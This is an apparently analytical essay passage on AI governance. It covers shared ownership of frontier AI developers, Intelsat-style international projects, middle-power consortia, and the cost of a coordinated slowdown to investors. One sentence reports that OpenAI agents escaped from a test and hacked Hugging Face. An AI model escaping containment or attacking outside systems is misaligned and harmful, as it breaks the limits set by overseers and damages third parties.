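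The model has two versions. In one, governments help a single company get far ahead by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. With a large lead, the company could pause to test its safeguards without being overtaken. In the other, several companies compete, as they do now, and one that pauses may lose its customers to the rest. Bostrom doesn't choose between them. The single company would end the race among American developers, but the Chinese government might see it as much like a national project with foreign shareholders.

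### Why a shareholder might not race

A state that owns part of the leading developer earns something when that developer wins, which lowers what the race models call enmity. Suppose a rival state could spend $250 billion on its own project, with a 30% chance of overtaking the leader and taking profits of $1 trillion. Without shares, it expects to gain:

0.3 × $1,000 billion − $250 billion = $50 billion

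If it owns 20% of the leader, it already expects $200 billion when the leader wins, so overtaking the leader is worth only $800 billion more:

0.3 × $800 billion − $250 billion = −$10 billion

The shares have made racing a bad investment. They would also make sabotage more expensive, since the state would be damaging its own property.

But the calculation leaves out security. If the state thought that having the most capable AI was worth even $34 billion to its armed forces, it would race, and China's annual defence budget is several times that. Bostrom accepts the objection, writing that shareholding is "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects, and that the host might refuse to sell them its best models however many shares they owned. He replies that they would have even more reason to race against an American government project or a closely held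 company. Shares might make a rival race a little less hard, and might persuade it not to race at all if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

The effect would also be one-sided. Chinese owners of American shares might care less about winning, but the US Treasury bars Americans from investing in China's most advanced developers, so the US government would care just as much. One of Bostrom's readers pointed out that China's weaker property rights would make it a poor host for foreign investors. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version of the model less likely but no less desirable. That seems right, but the model would ease the race between the two countries less than if each owned part of the other's developers.

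### Owners as defenders of the rules

Bostrom's argument rests partly on profits, but he also expects powerful shareholders to defend the company against governments, including their own. Multinationals sometimes invite prominent local families to invest in a mine or a power station for the same reason. American defence contractors protect themselves by spreading factories across politically important districts. An AI company employs few people relative to its value and may be blamed for job losses, so it would need shareholders as allies instead.

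Existing law should make the scheme quick to adopt. Companies already know how to list shares and courts already protect shareholders, whereas an international project would need a treaty first. Anthropic listed within about a month of making its prospectus public, although it had already gone through several confidential drafts. The promises to foreign owners would take longer, because a president can make a pledge quickly but a successor can withdraw it just as quickly, and a law or a treaty needs approval from Congress.

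Bostrom thinks property law may also hold up better than a treaty. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law. By contrast, the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it in American courts.

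Compensation protects a pension fund better than it protects a government that bought shares to have a say in AI, because the government would get money but lose its say. Bostrom also notes that emergency laws have let the United States freeze or seize foreigners' assets during national security crises. A rival state would most need its rights protected during such a crisis.

Bostrom therefore suggests making seizure harder in practice. The company could put data centres and copies of its models in several countries. He also describes a switch that would stop the company's American data centres unless enough foreign governments kept sending coded messages. If nine governments took part and at least four had to keep sending messages, any six could shut the data centres down by stopping theirs. He intends the switch to protect investors, but six governments could also use it to enforce a pause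 in training. It is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to it for either purpose.

### Restriction without seizure

The host can also heavily restrict a company's business without seizing it. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access to the models. Anthropic's investors kept their shares throughout, so a promise against seizure would not have protected them from these actions.

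Bostrom wants the host to have this power. He describes his model as a dual veto, in which a dangerous system goes ahead only if both the company and the government allow it, whereas a government project needs only the government's approval. Foreign shareholders would depend on this power for their safety, but it could also ruin their investment, so they would have to trust the US government to use it against dangerous models and not against foreign customers.

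### Is it fairer than a national project?

Bostrom argues that worldwide shareholding would be more equal than an American national project, and he supports this with Gini coefficients. A Gini coefficient measures how unequally people hold something, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to close to 1 if one person has everything.

To calculate it, economists line people up from poorest to richest and plot how much of the total the poorest 10% hold, then the poorest 20%, and so on. If B is the area under that curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they own a project equally and nobody else owns any of it, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle:

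B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

This figure is generous to the national project, since it assumes that every American has an equal stake and an equal influence.

The figure for worldwide shareholding is less certain because, according to Bostrom, standard databases don't measure it precisely. He starts from an estimate of 0.89 for all wealth and raises it to between 0.90 and 0.92, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but about 35% of wealth.

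A rough check suggests that it could be higher. If a fraction q of the world's people own any shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, the coefficient for everyone is:

1 − q × (1 − g)

If g is 0.7 and 30% of people own shares, directly or through a pension, the result is 0.91, in the middle of Bostrom's range. If only 14% do, it is 0.96, the same as for the national project. His comparison therefore depends on how many people own any shares.

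It also works better for profits than for votes. Suppose the public shares in a company like Anthropic were spread as widely as Bostrom assumes, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91, but seven founders held 50.1% of the votes. The coefficient for votes would be about 0.955, almost the same as for the national project. If a handful of people held all the Class C shares in the earlier example, it would be about 0.99. Bostrom says that votes as well as profits should ideally be widely spread, and these figures suggest that the fairness of his model would depend on spreading the votes.

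Open shareholding has a clearer advantage in where the owners live, which a Gini coefficient doesn't measure. A national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people and every other government. Anyone among them without savings would still get no vote under open shareholding. Bostrom replies that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't, and that taxes on the profits would pay for public services. But much of that tax would go to the host country, which he admits is a reason for other countries to prefer a joint project.

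Wei Dai, a computer engineer who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for making the world less safe. Bostrom answered that governments shouldn't confiscate gains retroactively but could tax them more heavily, for example by an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion or above 1% of GDP. Anthropic's founders wouldn't pay this extra tax, because their gains are below both thresholds. Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares before the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and they were worth $20 billion at the listing price. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. Bostrom wants some shares to go to organisations that work for everyone's benefit, and the pledge may do more than the tax to achieve that.

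### More shareholders who want speed

Shareholders may also prefer fast development to safe development, wherever they live. Bostrom answers that AI could affect them in so many other ways that they would care about more than dividends. He adds that a public benefit corporation could put its mission ahead of some profit, and that the host government could stop a dangerous AI model. The first argument is weak for small shareholders, who have little influence and would share in any disaster whether or not they owned stock. The argument about the host government is much stronger, but its veto doesn't require foreign shareholders. When a reader pressed him, Bostrom agreed that anyone who wants to stop AGI completely should choose a different governance model.

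Foreign ownership could make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. A government without a frontier developer now has little to lose from a pause. If its sovereign wealth fund held $50 billion of AI shares and a pause cut their price by 30%, it would lose $15 billion. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, argues that something similar happened in Norway, where the fund's stakes in oil companies didn't make those companies greener and the government's dependence on them held back climate policy. Norway is an imperfect example because it also produces oil, so its government would have had a reason to protect the industry even without owning shares in foreign oil companies. But any state whose budget comes to rely on AI profits would face the same risk.

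### How close Anthropic's listing came

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 had several of the features Bostrom describes. The company is a public benefit corporation, regulated by its government, that competes with several other companies. Ordinary people in 14 countries outside the United States could apply for shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*. India and Singapore had no official offer, but investors there could buy shares once trading began. Many in Singapore did, and online brokerages there said Anthropic was their most-traded stock that day, according to *Anthropic's listing draws massive interest from S'pore retail investors* (Lim, 2026).

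Most of the shares went to sovereign wealth funds and to long-only investors, which buy shares to hold rather than betting on falling prices. Hughes reports that the banks favoured American investors and gave no shares to more than half of the institutions that applied. Small investors in Britain and continental Europe got $1.1 billion of shares, those in Japan about $3 billion and those in Australia about $110 million. Together, these shares make up roughly 0.3% of the company and carry about 0.15% of the votes.

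Many other foreigners already had a diluted stake in AI through index funds. Prospect, a British magazine, calculates that seven technology companies with large AI investments make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, up from just over a fifth in 2022.

The listing was closest to Bostrom's model on profits and differed from it most on control. The founders' single share concentrates votes, as his Class C does, but nobody can buy it, and countries can't earn such a share by signing an agreement. Anthropic's first draft prospectus didn't include the founders' share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), so the company moved further from open control as it prepared to go public.

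The United States also gave foreign states no guarantee that it would not interfere with their shares, and the committee that reviews foreign investment can still examine a state fund that seeks influence. Anthropic has been less welcoming to rivals than Bostrom would like. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than 50% owned by businesses from China and other countries where it doesn't operate, as Deccan Chronicle's *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-Owned Entities* reported. That rule covers customers rather than shareholders, but a Chinese shareholder who couldn't use the product would have good reason to doubt that shares alone would keep China from falling behind.

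State investors have been buying American assets without such guarantees. The US received about 28% of sovereign wealth funds' disclosed investment in 2021 and more than 41% in 2025, according to IFSWF's *Concentration and Convergence* (2026). So guarantees may not be needed to attract foreign money. They would matter more for persuading a state to rely on an American company instead of building its own AI, but nobody has yet tried using them for this purpose.

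### Buying shares on citizens' behalf

Several proposals would spread ownership through public funds, which could reach people who will never open a brokerage account. Epstein's *Lead, Own, Share* (2025) considers three kinds of sovereign wealth fund: strategic funds that pursue national aims, stabilisation funds that cushion economic shocks, and savings funds that invest for the long term. These funds could buy anything from a small stake to a majority in data centres, chip suppliers or frontier developers. A savings fund would fit easily into Bostrom's model. A strategic fund that sought a majority would be trying to control the company, which could put it in conflict with the host.

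Ma (2026) argues in *AI needs its own sovereign fund* that governments should turn part of the wealth from AI into long-term public capital and reinvest the proceeds, rather than only paying citizens a dividend. Such a fund could help a country build its own AI industry, but this might add a competitor to the race that Bostrom hopes shareholding will make less intense.

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for an American fund goes much further. According to the Hoover Institution, his bill would require the leading AI companies to make a one-time transfer of 50% of their equity, along with votes and board seats. Hoover contrasts this with Norway's and Canada's funds, which were built from oil revenue and pension contributions. If the companies made the transfer by issuing new shares, a foreign fund that owned 4% would be left with 2%. Americans would own more of AI, but foreign governments would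 see the host take part of investors' stakes, which Bostrom wants it to promise never to do.

Governments without oil money could borrow to buy shares. Bostrom cites several papers that argue for debt-financed public investment in AI, including *Diversifying AI Ownership*, a 2025 working paper by Svarc and Hillebrandt. Another, by Barnard and Hillebrandt, presents the idea as a hedge against unemployment, since the shares should do best if AI replaces many workers. Suppose a government borrows $50 billion at 4% a year and puts it all into AI shares. After five years it owes about $61 billion. If the shares have tripled, it can repay the debt and keep $89 billion to support people who have lost their jobs, but if they have halved, it is $36 billion short.

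Borrowing would also give a government more reason to oppose a long pause, or to ask for compensation before accepting one. If an agreement to pause left the shares at the price the government paid, it would owe $11 billion with no gain to offset the debt, while a fund that had invested savings would have lost only time.

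## Sharing the cost through a joint international project

Bostrom's plan lets governments invest in existing companies. Governments could instead jointly fund an AI developer and decide what it builds. They have reason to do so when none of them can pay for it alone. They may also do so when one country could pay for everything but wants its partners' markets, equipment or consent.

Sharing works well for training because a model costs the same to develop however many countries use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Suppose a model costs $100 billion to develop and would be worth $30 billion to each of five countries. None of them would build it alone, but if all five split the cost equally, each pays $20 billion and gains $10 billion overall.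 A country that could use the model without contributing would gain more, so members need a way to charge outsiders.

### How Intelsat divided the votes

The main precedent is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to build and run a global network of communications satellites. Members paid for the satellites, earned a return on their investment and paid again when they used the system. Each member's share of the cost, called its quota, was also its share of the votes. Negotiators set the quotas by forecasting how much each country would use the network, based on international telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share.

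The United States started with 61 votes out of 100, Britain with 8.4, and France and West Germany with 6.1 each. These figures come from the annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966). Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the quotas add up to 100 only if it was 61.

Members tried to agree unanimously and usually did. When they couldn't, a simple majority decided ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone if members with another 8.5 votes attended the meeting. Fourteen important matters needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 more. For four of these (satellite types, budgets, contracts and launches), only 8.5 extra votes were needed if members were deadlocked after 60 days and the decision concerned the first global system.

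| Members voting with the United States | Their votes | When 12.5 are needed | When 8.5 are needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 8.4 | Fails | Fails |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | Fails | Passes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | Fails | Passes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Passes | Passes |

No important decision could pass without the United States, because the other members had only 39 votes between them. They needed more than 26.5 votes to block one. The European members had 30.5, so they could block a decision if they voted together, but not if Britain, France or West Germany voted differently. After 60 days, blocking a decision on the four matters took more than 30.5 votes, so Europe could no longer do it alone. Canada, Australia and Japan could then settle the question by voting with the United States.

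As more countries joined, everyone's quota shrank in proportion, but newcomers could never hold more than 17% in total. The American share therefore could not fall below:

61 × 0.83 ≈ 50.6%

Europe lost more from this than the United States did. At that point the European founders would have had about 25 votes but would have needed almost 37 to block an important decision. The United States could have passed anything with the newcomers' 17 votes, even if every other founder objected.

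The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected America's technical lead to shrink, so its allies wanted to bargain again later. An interview with Abbott Washburn on the website COMSAT History describes the early organisation as "very much a creature of the United States". The treaty obliged the United States to convene new talks, which began in 1969, and the permanent terms took effect in February 1973.

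The new terms capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, so the other members together always held a majority. Each member's investment was proportional to its use, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). If the United States had accounted for half the use, it would have provided half the investment but held only 40% of the votes.

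### Why the United States shared control

The United States did not need its allies' money to build the Intelsat system. Members expected the system to cost $200 million, of which the American quota was only $122 million. COMSAT, the private company that managed Intelsat and held the American quota, raised $200 million by selling shares, and investors wanted more shares than it offered. It had also ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed.

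In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, the US Congress made it national policy to build a global satellite network "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries". It did so for political reasons. The Soviet Union had put the first person in space, and the United States wanted a quick success in communications satellites, where it was ahead. It also hoped to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. Without government action, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built its own network, mainly for rich countries. A global network also needed ground stations, which foreign governments had to build or allow.

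America's allies had less choice. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Joining gave them access to American technology and some say over how the network developed.

Intelsat reached every inhabited region in 1969, about two years later than its members planned. A Soviet rival followed in 1971 but stayed small. Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competition had grown and the Cold War had ended.

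American companies lead in AI and have raised hundreds of billions of dollars from private investors, so the US government would again need a reason other than cost to share control. American developers depend on chip factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, which gives the government a reason it lacked in 1964. But partners with more to offer can also hold out for better terms. Forethought thinks the 1964 negotiations went quickly partly because Europe was so weak. The United States may also be less willing to share AI, which has far more military uses than a telephone satellite.

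### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill adapted these rules to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His project would have nine founding members. Five already share intelligence as the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to the chip supply chain. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

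The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, including those outside the project that agree not to train frontier models. The founders would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes.

The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about twice what xAI is thought to have used for Grok 4. Half the data centres would be in the United States. Every founding government would have a switch to turn them off in case one member tried to seize the project.

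The United States could make most decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The first condition is weaker than it looks. While the 23% is unsold, or if companies buy all of it, the United States has 52 of the 77 shares that carry votes:

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

That is already more than two-thirds. The second condition would be the real check on American power, since the United States would need five of the other eight founders to agree, and New Zealand's consent would count as much as Germany's.

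CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, goes further in that direction. Its members contribute in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on its council. Under CERN's rule, the United States would pay more than half the cost of a project with MacAskill's nine founders and have one vote in nine. An American president seems unlikely to accept that. The rule would suit a group in which no country's national income is so much larger than the others'.

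Would cost-sharing attract the United States? Suppose the project costs $500 billion. The countries that receive the free 10% pay nothing, so the owners of the other 90% have to cover everything. If they all pay the same price per share, the American bill is:

(52 ÷ 90) × $500 billion ≈ $289 billion

The United States would pay about 58% of the joint project's cost and receive 52% of the profits. It would risk less money than if it acted alone, but it would earn slightly less per dollar, in effect paying other countries to stay out of the race.

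MacAskill gives several other reasons for the United States to join. Foreign researchers might refuse to work on a purely American project. Partners could promise their best chips and chipmaking equipment to the joint project and withhold them from its rivals. If the United States refused to join, they could threaten to stop supplying it, sell to China instead or close their markets to American AI. He thinks these threats need not be very credible, because he is asking the United States to give up so little. Other governments would join mainly because they would otherwise have no control over AGI.

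How much the cost matters depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they think it will be about as important as electricity, they should welcome help paying for it. If they think it could soon improve itself very rapidly, they would pay almost anything, but their allies would be frightened enough to make much more serious threats. MacAskill thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first belief, but that a joint project is more likely to happen if they hold the second. He published the plan as unfinished work and worries that such a project could be slow, badly run or too powerful, though he tentatively prefers it to the alternatives.

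### Middle powers building together

Countries with substantial economies but no frontier developer that can match the leaders, often called middle powers, could also pool their money without the United States. Many became more interested in doing so when the US government briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the episode a reminder of how far the world depends on the whims of Washington.

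The best-known plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), came earlier, from a group that included the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Canadian research institute Mila. It argues that middle powers together have enough computing capacity, researchers and data to build frontier models. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who moved to America years ago, so it is a count of potential recruits rather than of researchers a project already has.

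The blueprint has no total budget, list of members or timetable. Abecassis and colleagues expect the infrastructure to cost "tens of billions", and project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster for it $20.6 billion. They count more than €20 billion of European Union commitments towards the cost. But these estimates leave out much of what a developer spends. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend roughly the projected cost of the 2028 cluster on compute and infrastructure in two quarters.

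Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a serious attempt at a joint international project would cost about $500 billion over four years. The first members would be the European Union, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea welcome to join. If all went well, the project could release a frontier model about two years after it began.

| Item | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- |
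| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power at the start | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

Leicht says his figures could be far off, but the chip estimate looks reasonable. The data centres would use 5–6 gigawatts, and building them would cost $190–228 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. Leicht budgets more than this because governments have little experience of building data centres.

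The plan would cost the European Union, Canada and Australia a combined $125 billion a year. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, or about $140 billion each on average, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The three economies together would therefore have to spend nearly as much as one of these companies. They could afford to, since the project would take about 0.5% of the roughly $25 trillion of goods and services they produce each year.

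Their governments are spending far less than this. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors. The full €30 billion would cover about 7% of Leicht's budget. Brookings points out that new joint borrowing would face legal challenges and that every member must agree to changes to the Union's long-term budget. Leicht himself doubts that any of this will happen.

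Political support is growing, though. In February, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposed that the European Union start a group of middle powers to pool the costs of frontier AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister called in October for like-minded countries to build and govern the technology together. Neither proposal came with funding on the scale Leicht describes.

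A smaller project could still be useful if it didn't try to match the leading models. Brookings recommends AI for hospitals, power grids and factories, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about having the most capable model. Leicht objects that a cheap general-purpose developer would be pointless, because allies can buy the best American models as long as the United States keeps selling them, and a model several months behind won't protect anyone if it stops. That seems too strong, since a hospital that lost access to an American model would still be much better off with a slightly older one than with none.

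### Leaks, delays and quarrels

Adding members to a joint project increases the number of people who could steal or leak a model. Intelsat members could use inventions from its contracts without paying royalties. That rule would be dangerous for frontier AI, but Intelsat made an exception for launch technology, which could also be used for missiles. Forethought suggests a similar compromise, in which a few founders get full technical access and later members get less.

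MacAskill would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder only a part, so that nobody could unlock the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This would protect stored copies fairly well, but it would help less while the model is running, because the chips then need the complete weights and his project would have data centres in several countries. Whether nine governments would leak more than one also depends on what the other eight would do if they were excluded. Some might try to steal the model or build their own with weaker security.

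A joint project could also be too slow. Intelsat's members took more than two years to agree on its permanent terms and nearly two more to bring them into force, while some Chinese developers have needed only a few months to match a leading AI model. Intelsat's interim terms took only two years from the American law to signature, because a small group negotiated them and left the hardest questions for later. MacAskill copies this approach by making his treaty temporary. He would also let the United States decide routine matters, but middle powers could not do the same because none of them would have a majority. Abecassis and colleagues would instead let appointed managers run the project while governments supervise. Leicht would run it like a private company and have each government appoint a senior official to deal with it.

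Members of a joint project may also quarrel over who gets the work. Intelsat's sensible rule was to buy the best equipment at the best price and spread contracts in proportion to quotas only when bids were equally good. European countries have found this restraint difficult in AI. According to Brookings, they still compete over where to put computing power, whose company should lead and who should pay. Leicht would accommodate some of this competition by spreading offices and data centres across several countries, although each extra site makes the project harder to run as well as more popular.

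A member might also leave. The United States could offer one country data centres or guaranteed access to its models in return for dropping out, and Leicht thinks Britain would be an obvious target. He suggests making members commit most of their money in advance. Intelsat had a milder form of commitment. Under its *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964, Philippine Supreme Court E-Library), a country that left still owed its share of contracts already signed, and one that paid more than three months late lost its rights. But no member had to contribute beyond its share of the original $200 million. A limit like that would cause trouble for an AI project that needed more money each year, because a government could stop paying without leaving.

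### One more developer in the race

MacAskill's project would affect the race differently from the middle-power plans. Its members would stop training frontier models outside the project, so several American developers would work on one effort. If the project had a large lead, it could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. But to get that lead, it would first train much larger models, which would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts AGI arriving sooner in exchange for more control later.

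A middle-power project would add a competitor. In the earlier contest example, a government subsidy that brought in a fourth developer raised total race spending from 600 to 675. Leicht's project would also be a publicly funded entrant, backed by governments that care about more than profit. Abecassis and colleagues reply that their partnership doesn't have to lead the field and could focus on reliable models, which might push other developers to compete on safety. But they also hope it could match or even pass the frontier, and a rival in Washington or Beijing would probably plan for that.

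The same project could give its members bargaining power. MacAskill includes an independent allied programme among the threats that might persuade the United States to share control. This would ease the race only if the members were willing to stop. They could commit in their founding treaty to accept any limit on training that the United States and China both accept, which would at least assure the two leaders that the project wouldn't overtake them during a pause.

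China is a problem for MacAskill's plan as well. A country that stayed outside and gave up frontier training would receive part of the free 10%, half of which is divided equally among countries and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get around 0.9% of the project. It could join and buy more, but only from the 23% on sale, and it would never have a founder's say in major decisions. The project would also cut China off from AI-related trade if it refused. In the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to race, even a 20% stake was barely enough to dissuade it, and that example left out the military value of winning.

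## What a coordinated slowdown would cost investors

On 4 June 2026, three days after confidentially applying to list its shares, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Anthropic expected that it would slow down too if well-funded developers in several countries stopped on the same terms, each had proof that the others had stopped, and they had settled what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. It thought a pause by one company would accomplish "much less", because it would mainly change who was in front.

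On 28 July, employees of several developers published a shorter statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signers that day, including 267 who stayed anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

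Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* repeats an estimate that the letter's signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Developers pay their staff partly in shares, so many signers were asking for something that could cost them money.

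Amodei went further on 12 September and called on companies to slow down now. They would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He said this did not mean halting training, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Altman and Musk agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the four biggest developers' new position as safety over growth, "even at a cost".

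### What Anthropic told its investors

Six weeks later, Anthropic had to explain its position on pacing AI development to potential investors in its prospectus. It again said it would slow down only with the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is to get AI to improve itself ("closing the loop"), and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

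A pacing agreement would restrict the work that investors value most, so shareholders could lose more than a few months of profit. Regulators might hold that work back until they thought it was safe. But Anthropic would have less reason to fear losing to a rival if the agreement also restricted the rival.

Anthropic warned that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious competitors, Yeni Şafak reported. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had raised a similar concern in February to explain why it dropped its commitment to pause alone. Such promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", he said in an interview quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would delay products or limit what Anthropic could earn from its best models.

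OpenAI made a more demanding promise years earlier. Its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. Keeping that promise would cost OpenAI's shareholders far more than a delay would.

OpenAI has already interrupted its own work. In July it paused model training after its agents escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September it held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, the Los Angeles Times reported. Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety, according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026). A large developer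 can evidently bear a short interruption alone, but investors can learn little from these episodes about the cost of stopping for a year.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics noticed that Anthropic made its call in June close to when it applied to list its shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argues that a reputation for safety helps the company justify a high share price. Anthropic supported its warning by reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, which also advertises Claude. Five days after the warning, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

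Others suspected Anthropic wanted protection from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it was seeking government intervention to hold back cheaper open models. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown.

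But Anthropic would have to stop too. Its newest models bring in most of its revenue, and followers could catch up with it during a pause. Anthropic's listing also doesn't explain why about 350 people at OpenAI signed the July statement, or why Altman supported pacing after dismissing Anthropic's warnings as "fear-based marketing". The suspicion that all the leaders, including OpenAI, would gain from keeping newcomers out is harder to answer.

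Whether investors in trailing developers would gain from a slowdown depends on its terms. If governments banned any model more capable than today's best, trailing developers could still catch up, and the leaders would lose their advantage. If governments instead let each developer spend 5% of its compute on new capabilities, a developer with 10 gigawatts could do ten times as much research as one with 1 gigawatt, so the leaders would probably stay ahead.

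A selfish motive could make an agreement last, since a developer that profits from a rule has a reason to keep it. That motive would be a greater problem for countries outside the agreement. Chinese officials, for example, would have less reason to accept the rules if they thought the rules protected American shareholders.

### Who would lose money

Developers can stop training without switching off their chips, because the same chips can serve customers. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require developers to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Developers would have to publish almost all the code and results of the safety research, so a company that secretly used that 25% to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals.

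Suppose a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half for research and half to serve customers, who pay it $90 billion. Under the 70% rule, it has another $20 billion of computing to sell. If it can charge only half its old price for this, revenue still rises by:

$20 billion × (90 ÷ 50) × ½ = $18 billion

The developer in the example now takes in $108 billion, so its $10 billion loss before staff and other costs becomes an $8 billion profit. That would satisfy lenders for a year. But developers have contracts for much more computing than they use today, and The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't cancel most of its contracts. If the example developer's computing bill rises to $150 billion the next year and its revenue stays at $108 billion, it will be $42 billion short. Lenders would then depend on its savings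 for repayment.

Customers might not buy that much more of an old model. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, told Yeni Şafak that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI as long as use keeps growing at its current pace. But use has grown partly because the models have improved.

Shareholders could lose money even in the year when the developer's finances improve, because they pay mostly for profits they expect much later, and a pause postpones those profits.

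Chip makers would suffer sooner because their sales depend on how fast computing capacity grows. Suppose developers have 100 units of capacity and order 65 more, 50 to expand and 15 to replace old chips. If a slowdown cuts the expansion to 10, they order only 25. Chip sales fall by more than 60% even though capacity still grows by 10%. Economists call this the accelerator effect, and it would also hit the companies that build data centres. A chip maker could therefore oppose a limit that its customers' lenders would accept.

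### What a delay is worth to an owner

A delay can also make owners richer if it prevents a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe did not affect an investor's earlier choice between shares and bonds, because buying either one leaves that chance unchanged, but it matters here because a slowdown could change it.

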